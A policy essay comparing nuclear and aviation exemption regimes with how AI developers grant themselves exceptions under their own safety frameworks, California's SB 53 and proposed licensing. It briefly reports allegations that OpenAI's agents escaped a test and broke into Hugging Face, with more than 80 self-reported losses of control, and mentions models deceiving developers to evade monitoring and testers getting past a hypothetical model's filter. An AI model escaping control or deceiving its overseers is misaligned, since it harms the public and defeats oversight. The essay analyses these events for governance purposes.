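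Anyone with an interest can apply for an exemption, and the NRC can also grant one on its own initiative. Under eCFR's *Specific exemptions*, the online text of the rule (10 CFR 50.12), an exemption must be lawful, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with the country's defence and security. There must also be special circumstances, of which the rule lists six:

- the regulation conflicts with another NRC requirement;
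- applying it wouldn't serve its purpose, or isn't necessary to do so;
- complying would cost far more than the NRC expected when it adopted the regulation, or far more than it costs similar operators;
- the exemption would bring a safety benefit that makes up for any loss of safety;
- the relief is temporary and the operator has tried in good faith to comply;
- the NRC didn't consider some other important circumstance when it adopted the regulation, and an exemption would be in the public interest.

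The NRC can consider an exemption because of hardship, but it can't grant one that poses an undue risk. The last circumstance is very broad. If an exemption depends on it alone, the NRC's top manager must consult the commissioners first.

An amendment usually involves more public scrutiny, because people whose interests it affects can request a hearing. The NRC can issue the amendment before holding a hearing if it finds that the change would not significantly raise the probability or consequences of an accident, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a safety margin.

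The NRC can also shorten or skip the advance notice when waiting would force a plant to shut down. According to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), part of its enforcement manual, an operator does not qualify if it could have applied in time for the full notice period.

### Breaking a licence condition for a few days

A reactor's licence specifies which equipment must work and how long the plant can run without it. For example, the operator might have three days to repair a backup generator before having to shut the reactor down. If the repair takes four days, there may not be time for even an emergency amendment to the licence.

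The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regards steady operation at full power and complete shutdown as the two safest states for a reactor, and moving between them can increase the risk. It may therefore agree not to enforce, for a short time, a licence condition that would require a shutdown. The operator still violates its licence, but the NRC doesn't punish the violation.

The operator usually makes its case by telephone. It must explain what failed, how long the repair will take, why it couldn't reasonably have avoided the problem, and which compensating measures it will use. The NRC's staff assess the risk themselves, and an inspector based at the plant checks the operator's claims as far as is practical. The head of the NRC's regional office decides, with the agreement of managers at headquarters.

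One of the tests is numerical. The operator estimates how much the fault increases the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core, and multiplies this by the length of the exception:

added risk = (probability per year with the fault − normal probability per year) × duration in years

The guideline is an added risk of no more than 5 in 10 million. Suppose the normal probability is 1 in 100,000 a year and the fault raises it to 4 in 100,000. Five days would add about 4.1 in 10 million, but seven days would exceed the guideline by adding about 5.8 in 10 million. If a compensating measure, such as postponing other maintenance, halved the increase, the operator could run for twelve days within the guideline. But it would still have to explain why it couldn't get an amendment sooner. One part of the manual calls for this explanation for periods longer than five days, and another for periods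 longer than 72 hours.

An operator that misses the guideline can make a qualitative case instead. But the NRC won't use enforcement discretion for planned maintenance, for a violation that has already happened, for a change it has already refused on technical grounds, or to let a reactor exceed a safety limit in its licence. The operator has to keep to its licence while the NRC decides, so it must begin shutting down if the time runs out first.

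The NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for South Carolina Electric & Gas Company* (2003) concerned a plant's power supplies. The company made its request by telephone on 6 February and in writing the next day. Under the current manual, the operator has two working days to submit its request in writing, and the NRC has two more to reply. The NRC publishes its reply even if it refuses the request, in which case it must say which criteria the operator failed to meet.

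NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists 53 decisions from 2010 to 2025. Two were refusals, and one extended an earlier permission. The small number of refusals may make the NRC look more lenient than it is, because operators often discuss a problem informally with the NRC before making a request, and the list doesn't include requests they decided not to make. The total, about three a year for an industry with dozens of reactors, is more informative.

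When the NRC grants an exception, it normally still takes enforcement action over the mistakes that made the exception necessary, but its fines are modest. According to NRC figures, it issued 14 violation notices with proposed fines in 2024, totalling $188,000 across all kinds of licence holders. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so a forced shutdown would cost its operator much more than a typical fine.

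### Acting first in an emergency

In an emergency, a reactor operator can depart from its licence without asking the regulator if doing so is immediately necessary to protect the public and there is no obvious way to protect them adequately within the licence. The same test applies to reactors licensed under the newer Part 53 (eCFR).

Someone at the plant still has to approve the departure. At existing reactors, this person must be at least a licensed senior operator, according to NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. The plant then has to notify the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour at most. Operators can use this power only to protect the public, not to avoid losing money.

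### Diablo Canyon's missed deadline

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant. In 2009 it applied to renew both reactors' licences, but withdrew the application in 2018 because the state didn't expect to need the power. In September 2022, after drought, wildfires and heat waves strained the grid, California passed a law directing PG&E to keep the plant open.

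By then, PG&E had missed the deadline for keeping its licences valid during a renewal review. If an operator applies at least five years before its licence expires, the licence stays valid until the NRC decides. Diablo Canyon's licences had less than three years left. Without an exemption, PG&E would have had to shut each reactor when its licence expired if the NRC was still reviewing the application.

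| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | PG&E asks the NRC to resume its old review or grant an exemption from the deadline |
| 24 January 2023 | The NRC refuses to resume the review |
| 2 March 2023 | The NRC grants the exemption, provided that PG&E submits an adequate application by the end of the year |
| 28 April 2023 | Three campaign groups challenge the exemption in court |
| 7 November 2023 | PG&E applies for renewal |
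| 29 April 2024 | The court upholds the exemption |
| 2 November 2024 | The first reactor's original licence would have expired |
| 2 April 2026 | The NRC renews both licences |

The NRC explained its decision in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company; Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2023). No statute required the five-year deadline, and before 1992 an operator could apply as little as 30 days before its licence expired. PG&E argued that the deadline would cause undue hardship and that circumstances had changed. The NRC relied on the second argument, because it hadn't considered anything like California's new law and electricity shortages when it set the deadline.

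On safety, the NRC argued that the exemption wouldn't change how the plant operated. Inspections would continue, and the NRC could still suspend the licences. The NRC would have about 11 months to review the application before the first licence expired, instead of the usual 18. But it had already reviewed part of the old application, and it thought 11 months was enough to find anything that needed immediate action.

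This reasoning is weaker than it sounds, because a reactor ages even if it operates in the same way. Judge Callahan (2024), in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. USNRC*, noted that the NRC had recognised that ageing could create different risks after 40 years. The first reactor's old licence remained valid for 17 months past its expiry date while the NRC was deciding whether to allow 20 more years of operation.

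The NRC called the exemption an administrative change to a schedule. Callahan disagreed when deciding whether her court could hear the case, because in practice the exemption had "modified the terms of the licenses". But the court found that the NRC had acted lawfully and had adequately explained its decision. It also found that the NRC didn't need to hold a hearing, because an exemption isn't a licensing proceeding.

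The choice between an exemption and an amendment affects how much say the public gets, even if the result is similar. Callahan cited another court's remark that "little appears to distinguish" the two under the NRC's regulations. A regulator can also have a less demanding route, as governments did with antidumping duties. Although the NRC called this exemption "one-time", it had granted similar ones to at least three other plants.

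A court did hear the groups' objections, and the NRC had to defend its written reasons under a published test. The groups could sue because some of their members lived within 50 miles of the plant, close enough for an accident to harm them.

### Exemptions for aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a stricter test in one respect, because 14 CFR Part 11 requires applicants to explain how an exemption would benefit the public as a whole, so their own savings aren't enough. They must also explain why the exemption wouldn't harm safety, or how it would keep the public at least as safe as the rule does.

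Applicants for an FAA exemption are supposed to file at least 120 days before they need it. The FAA normally publishes a summary and usually allows 20 days for comments, but it can skip this step for good cause, for example if it has already granted identical relief. If the FAA refuses, the applicant has 60 days to ask it to reconsider, and must present an important new fact or show that the FAA made a significant mistake. The applicant can also go to a federal appeals court.

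Boeing asked the FAA for a temporary exemption for the 737 MAX 7, a small version of the MAX that the agency had not yet approved. The plane's engine anti-ice system could overheat part of the engine housing, and pieces might break off. Boeing wanted to deliver the plane before it had a permanent fix. As a compensating measure, pilots would limit their use of the system in dry air.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of a different MAX model in flight. A senator and pilots' representatives objected to the exemption, and Boeing withdrew its request that month, so the MAX 7 had to wait for the fix. Public notice mattered because it gave opponents a specific request to object to before the FAA decided.

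### Faults an aircraft may fly with

The FAA and the manufacturer work out in advance a master list of which equipment can be out of order on each type of aircraft, and under what conditions. This means airlines don't have to petition the FAA every time a reading light or a spare radio fails. Each airline bases its own minimum equipment list on the master list. The airline's list can be stricter but not looser, and the FAA has to authorise it.

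The manufacturer and the FAA consider what would happen if another part failed during the same flight. An entry may require the crew to avoid icy weather, or a mechanic to lock a faulty part in a safe position. The list can't include equipment that is essential for safe flight in all conditions, such as the wings and engines. It also assigns each permitted fault a repair deadline:

| Category | Deadline for repair, not counting the day of discovery |
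|---|---|
| A | The period stated in the entry |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

If a crew finds a category C fault on 1 June, the airline has until the end of 11 June to repair it. Some airlines have permission to extend category B and C deadlines, but they have to tell the FAA. They can't extend category A or D deadlines this way. If the deadline passes, or if the faulty equipment isn't on the list and the plane needs it, the plane stays on the ground until mechanics fix the fault or the FAA permits a special flight, usually without passengers, to a repair base.

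Engineers write the list of permitted faults in advance, without a full plane waiting at the gate. The pilot and mechanics then check whether a fault is on the list and whether they can meet the conditions, so the airline's managers have little room to argue that a particular flight is too important to cancel. The pilot can refuse to fly even if the list permits it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator's decisions depend on what it knows, and much of that comes from the company it regulates. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every detail of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs and tests on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays them and can make their working lives unpleasant.

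Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The plane had new software called MCAS that could automatically push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. The plane's pilot manuals didn't explain MCAS.

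Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

An independent regulator can't weigh evidence that a company keeps from it. A US House committee investigation found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't share this with the FAA.

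The FAA also seriously mishandled evidence it did have. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and relied on reminding pilots how to handle the malfunction. This was in effect an exception, with the reminders as the compensating measure. The second crash happened less than five months after the first.

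The MCAS failure on the MAX occurred in the ordinary approval process, not under an exemption from the rules, but a regulator often relies on the same company and engineers when it judges an exemption. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with them. Congress didn't end delegation; ending it would have required the FAA to hire many more specialists.

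### Captured and slow regulators

Critics also accuse regulators of siding with the industry, which economists call regulatory capture. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo Canyon Cleared to Operate Through 2045* (2026) quoted Linda Seeley, who called the NRC "a hand-servant to the industry". Her group, Mothers for Peace, was one of those that had sued. She said the NRC had renewed the licences without test results on whether radiation had made part of the first reactor brittle. PG&E says the plant is safe.

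The number of approvals doesn't show whether the NRC is too lenient, because operators may apply only when they expect to qualify. Diablo Canyon's licence renewal was the 100th the NRC had issued, according to POWER's *NRC Extends Operating License for California's Diablo Canyon Nuclear Plant*. The NRC does sometimes refuse requests. It denied Duke, an electricity company, two more years to meet a fire-protection rule after analysing the risk, according to a critic's slides, EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*. The slides also criticise the NRC for tolerating other violations without the structured analysis it requires for enforcement discretion.

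A regulator can also relax a rule for everyone before formally changing it. Pham (2026), in *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002*, told NRC inspectors not to cite plants for certain violations of the rules on reporting non-emergency events. The instruction was to last until 23 November 2026, or until new rules removed the requirements. The expiry date is a useful limit, but individual operators didn't have to justify an exception.

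Slow decisions are also a problem. The NRC took four months to decide on one filing deadline for Diablo Canyon, and its renewal review took more than two years. AI developers can release several models in that time. The NRC can decide within hours when it uses enforcement discretion, but it already has inspectors at the plant, risk models of it and staff who know its equipment.

### What AI lacks

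Nuclear operators have had too few core accidents to estimate the risk by counting them. Instead, they record how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and use models to calculate which combinations of failures could damage a core. The results are uncertain, but the operator and the NRC can put the same failure rates into the calculation and argue about any difference in the results.

Nobody can do this calculation properly for Heron and its faulty filter. Heron's developer can measure how often testers get past the filter, but it doesn't know how many real customers would try, how many of them could use the answers to make a weapon, or how many people such a weapon would kill. Comparing the product of three guesses with a limit of 5 in 10 million would be meaningless.

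AI failures are also less independent than many mechanical ones. A phrasing that defeats Heron's filter works wherever customers use the same version, and anyone can post it online, whereas a worn pump in one plant doesn't wear out the pumps in others. Nuclear engineers also worry about common causes of failure, such as a flood that disables both backup generators, but they can inspect the generators and move one to higher ground. The MAX is a closer comparison because its worst problems were in software and in assumptions about how people would react, where its failure estimates were least reliable.

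When regulators refuse an exception, they also need a safe condition for the licensee to return to. A reactor can shut down, although it still needs cooling, and an aircraft can stay at the gate. Heron's developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published.

Some parts of these regimes don't need failure rates. An AI developer and a regulator could agree before a release which safeguards may fail, for how long, and what must happen meanwhile. If the staff who read Heron's suspicious traffic were unavailable, for instance, the interface might stay open for one day to vetted customers only. If the filter failed, the interface would close immediately. The developer and regulator would have to set these limits by judgement, but the developer couldn't renegotiate them on the day of the failure.

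## What binds AI developers without a licence

If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refuses an exception, a reactor's operator has to follow the rule or shut down. AI developers in the United States don't need a licence to release a model, so no agency routinely reviews their requests for exceptions. But some laws now require the largest developers to follow the frameworks they write, and older laws let a state sue a company for misleading the public about safety.

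### California makes developers follow their own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53*, 2025).

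The developer has to describe how it sets thresholds, applies protections and reviews them before a release, but it chooses the thresholds and protections itself. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Heron's developer therefore didn't have to promise a filter on every product, but once it has made that promise in its legal framework, releasing Heron without a working filter is a violation.

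The developer has to comply with its framework as written, including any exceptions in it. If the framework lets the chief executive sign sixty-day waivers, a signed waiver is lawful. SB 53 punishes a release in breach but leaves the other routes open:

| Route | Position under SB 53 | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver that the framework allows | Lawful | Nothing about the waiver as such |
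| Clause already in the framework | Lawful | Nothing about its use as such |
| Finding that the threshold was not reached | Lawful if the developer followed its own method | A summary of the assessment and its results, by the release date |
| Amendment | Lawful | The new text and a justification, within 30 days |
| Release in breach | Violation | No admission of the breach, but no false claim of compliance either |

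The 30-day deadline for publishing an amended framework starts when the developer makes the amendment. Suppose Heron's developer narrows its filter rule on 1 March and releases Heron the next day. It can wait until 31 March to publish the new rule. A court might hold the company to the old text until then, because the law requires it to comply with its published framework, but SB 53 doesn't settle this. The deadline applies only to a "material modification", which the law doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2025). A company could call a looser rule a clarification and argue that it doesn't have to justify the change.

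A developer has no general duty to report a departure from its framework. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow the framework, but it doesn't have to list the steps it skipped. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it describes the redactions where it can and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

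California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days. If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model that escapes its developer's control. However, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt. If testers beat Heron's filter and nobody misuses the model, the developer doesn't have to report it.

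Under SB 53, staff who assess and manage the most serious risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and their employer can't lawfully retaliate. They can also report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if nobody has broken the framework. This would cover a reckless waiver that the framework permits. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

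The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The smallest company subject to the full duties has revenue of about $500 million. If Heron brought in $6 million a year, two months of lost sales would equal the maximum fine for one violation. The fine alone would rarely make a company wait, though a breach could cost more if a court found several violations or customers left.

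SB 53 gives no agency the power to stop a release. A developer can publish its transparency report on the same day as the model, and the state's main remedy is to seek a penalty afterwards.

It also isn't always clear which document the company has to obey. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is higher, starting at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company can cover the risks in between in a separate document written for the law, as OpenAI does with its Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic also wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises this as one submission for the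 law and another "for real". If only the legal document counts as the framework, a company could break a stricter promise in its better-known policy without violating its duty to comply with the framework, though it would still have to avoid misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. The amended text from the New York State Senate uses the same words, "write, implement, comply with", for a large developer's framework. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must review their frameworks every year and are the only ones who face civil enforcement.

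New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers lowered the fines and dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections from the final version. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* puts the penalties at $1 million per violation, rising to $3 million for later ones.

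A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may matter more than the fines because it can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It might be able to use that power to ask for more detail about how developers handle exceptions. As in California, a developer can publish its transparency report when it releases the model, so the report doesn't create a waiting period (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Companies that only build products on someone else's model aren't frontier developers under the law, so Heron's thirty vetted customers would have no duties, even if one of them removed a protection.

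Illinois' SB 315 is a transparency bill like the California and New York laws. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists it with those laws as measures that Anthropic supported. By June 2026, Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough and wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw dangerous models.

The European Union comes closer to this because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks those models create. This duty comes from the Act, so a developer can't remove it by amending its own safety framework.

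Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, follow it, and go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They may revise the framework, but they must record what they changed and why, and send the new text to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days. Signatories first judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable, but the Commission can examine that judgement and disagree.

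The Commission doesn't approve each model before release, but it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer if it refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €10 billion, that is €300 million.

The EU is weaker than California on public disclosure. California's transparency reports are public, while the EU AI Act requires developers to disclose directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). This lets regulators read details that would be dangerous to publish, but it gives outsiders less chance to notice a departure that the regulator has missed or tolerated.

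### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, was foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. No court has ruled on these claims.

The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the two older laws under which he brought the case, the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. The complaint makes no separate claim under SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state can use that law to pursue violations of others.

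In the complaint's opening paragraphs, the state relies on OpenAI's promises rather than on SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It claims that OpenAI instead ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". These paragraphs don't name the Preparedness Framework, so the case isn't yet a clear test of whether a court would enforce that document.

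The state's other claim, public nuisance, doesn't depend on a promise. It covers things that harm a community or a large number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's argument that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If a court accepted this argument, a developer could be liable even if its framework permitted everything it did. A signed waiver would offer little protection, and might help the state prove that management knew about the danger.

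California says in its complaint that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. These are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

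OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI developer has found. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would keep doing so. In a statement quoted in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, he also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards.

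The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it gained through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, but $5 billion if it instead counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers.

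The request for an injunction probably matters more than the penalties, because SB 53 doesn't provide for injunctions when a developer breaches its framework. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor its tests or isolate its models, and OpenAI couldn't waive that order on its own. But a judge can act only after someone sues, and has less technical help than a regulator with its own staff.

If the deception claim succeeds, companies will have a reason to announce their exceptions. Suppose Heron's developer tells customers that every product has a reliable filter, then quietly waives the filter for its programming interface. A state could argue that the statement has become misleading. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had announced the waiver, and also weaker if it had never promised anything as definite as a filter.

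### The White House accord and Claude Fable 5

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September, he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of protection. The first is controls on models during training and release. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor and a board committee provide further oversight.

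*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord creates no new legal requirements, and a company that departs from it needs nobody's permission and faces no penalty under it. OpenAI has since hired outside assessors, partly to meet its commitments, so the accord may have changed what companies do. A state might argue that a company misled the public by signing the accord and then ignoring it, but nobody has tested that argument in court.

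The government can also act against a particular model. In 2026, a US restriction took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline, although Anthropic had no licence that an agency could suspend. The absence of a licensing system therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer's models will stay available. One reason for developers to favour licensing is that they would know beforehand which test they had to pass and how to contest the result.

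### Exceptions with and without a licence

The table uses a licensed reactor as its example of the stricter kind of regime, though aviation's rules are similar on most of these points. The other two columns describe an AI developer before and after a law like SB 53.

| | Reactor with a licence | Voluntary AI framework | AI framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the exception? | The regulator | The company's management | The company's management |
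| By what test? | A published legal test, including no undue risk to the public | Whatever the company wrote, often that the risk is "acceptable" | Whatever the company wrote, with no legal minimum |
| With what notice? | Normally 30 days for comments on a licence amendment, but often none before an exemption | Whatever the company promised | Up to 30 days after an amendment, and none specifically for a waiver |
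| What follows a refusal? | The operator obeys the rule or shuts down | The company waits, or management changes the rule | The company waits, or management changes the rule and publishes a reason |
| What follows a breach? | Violation notices, fines and possible suspension of the licence | Bad publicity, and perhaps a suit for misleading the public | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation, as well as those risks |

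SB 53 changes the last row a lot and the others much less. The attorney general can punish Heron's developer for breaking its own rule, but the developer still decides what the rule is and who may be excused from it. If its safety team refuses an exception, management can overrule the refusal.

### Precise promises become riskier

A law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company a reason to promise less. Heron's developer could write that every product needs a filter that testers can't reliably get round. The attorney general could then prove a breach with one test report. If the developer promised only "appropriate safeguards", the attorney general would have to argue about what was appropriate, probably against the company's own experts. The specific promise protects the public better but exposes the company to more legal risk.

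Vague wording isn't good evidence that lawyers have weakened a safety framework, because developers had reasons to be vague before anyone could sue them over it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early safety commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases, tests and improves. He expected the commitments to be vague and poorly justified at first, because nobody yet understood the risks well. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk dates from April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53.

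SB 53 partly offsets companies' incentive to avoid precise promises, because it makes amendments easy. A company can risk a precise promise more readily if it can later change it by publishing a few paragraphs of justification. A mandatory 90-day wait before any loosened rule took effect would make precise promises more binding, but it would also give companies a stronger reason not to make them. Making amendments harder therefore works best when the law also requires a minimum level of detail.

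The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by asking signatories to define measurable levels of risk. New York's new office might do the same through its rules. Legislators could also encourage honesty, for example by setting a lower penalty when a company reports its own departure before anyone else discovers it. Heron's developer might then keep the precise rule and report the sixty-day exception, since the penalty it could avoid with the vague rule would be smaller.

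Anthropic decided against describing its future safeguards vaguely, but a law has to work for a company that would choose to be vague. Mowshowitz doubts that legislators could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He thinks such reports work well when their writers accept the reports' purpose. When the writers don't accept it, he thinks the most outsiders can do is notice.

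### Amodei's proposals for a stronger law

The main argument for licensing is that the person who decides on an exception shouldn't gain from it. A licence would also weaken the case for a competitor clause. If every developer in a country must meet the same condition, none loses customers to a domestic rival that skips it. Developers could still lose customers to foreign rivals, unless those rivals also need a licence to sell there.

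In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal system based partly on aviation, in which models would pass an inspection before release. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. Qualified third parties would test their models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

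Amodei went further on 30 November, with five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises them:

- Developers would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
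- A new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing further.

The second principle is the closest to a licence. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that this principle would let the government block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, "subject to a defined administrative process".

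It matters a great deal whether the developer must wait for approval or may proceed until someone objects. If the regulator is too short of staff to look at Heron, the model stays off the market if it needs a licence but goes on sale if the regulator only has the power to block it. The comparison with aircraft inspections suggests that developers would have to wait, whereas a power to block suggests that they might not. Either rule would also need exceptions. For example, a developer might want to use a model before the 60 days are up to repair a dangerous flaw, and the law would have to specify who could agree to that.

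In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm. Cases like California's would then still be possible, even against a developer with the regulator's approval.

### Objections to licensing

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time is bound to fail. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for any system that approves models by default. A regulator could instead refuse approval whenever the evidence is unclear, but if Westover and Sheffield are right about the evidence, it would have to refuse almost every model.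 That would amount to a pause, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence and pause advanced development until the US has comprehensive federal rules. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI doesn't think Amodei's waiting periods are long enough. He told TechCrunch that the industry could still get "dangerously close" to AI that improves itself without human involvement.

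Others expect the industry to control the regulator. HotAir, a conservative commentary site, argues that the outside auditors would come from a small network of organisations with ties to Anthropic and its funders. Its tone is hostile, but the field is small, and many experts have worked for or taken money from someone with a stake in the result. The government could choose the testers itself, pay them from a fee on all developers and exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company under review, though excluding them would leave fewer experts to choose from.

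Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the whole plan would fail if the regulator did. In comments reported by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out everyone else. The size limits in Anthropic's June proposal partly address this last concern by exempting small companies, but a company would face the full cost of compliance just as it grew large enough to compete. The limits also don't protect against a bad official, which is a reason to have published criteria, written reasons and appeals to a court.

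Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them, although Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock says the only federal bill that the company's lobbyists have supported was an industry draft from October 2026. It would have overridden certain state laws and limited the government's power to block models to cases of imminent catastrophic harm. In a case like Heron's, the government might never be able to show that a catastrophe was imminent, because a weak filter raises the chance of an attack at some unknown time.

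There is also a case for relying on the courts instead. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, would require developers to disclose how they manage risk but wouldn't regulate development itself. Existing liability law would deal with actual harm, and states would hold off on several kinds of AI law for three years. This avoids writing today's guesses into law, a danger Karnofsky also warned about. It works best for harms a company can pay for. If Heron helped someone kill thousands of people, a judgment against its developer would come too late to save them and might far exceed the company's assets. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, which seems better for this kind of harm.

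The idea also faces political obstacles. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, and he thinks an AI bill could probably get them. But Trump opposes binding regulation and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favour, it would need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 other senators. Wiblin thinks smaller measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports, may have a better chance.

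A state could also regulate exceptions without licensing models. Developers would still write their own thresholds but would have to notify a state office before using a waiver or loosening a rule, and the office would have a short time to object. Heron's developer might file its sixty-day waiver with the test results and the safety team's objections, then wait ten days. The office would only need to decide whether the company had a good enough reason to depart from its own rule, not how much danger is acceptable in general. It would still need technical staff. A developer with a vague framework would have little to file, so the law would have to require rules definite enough for an official to see when a company wants to break them.
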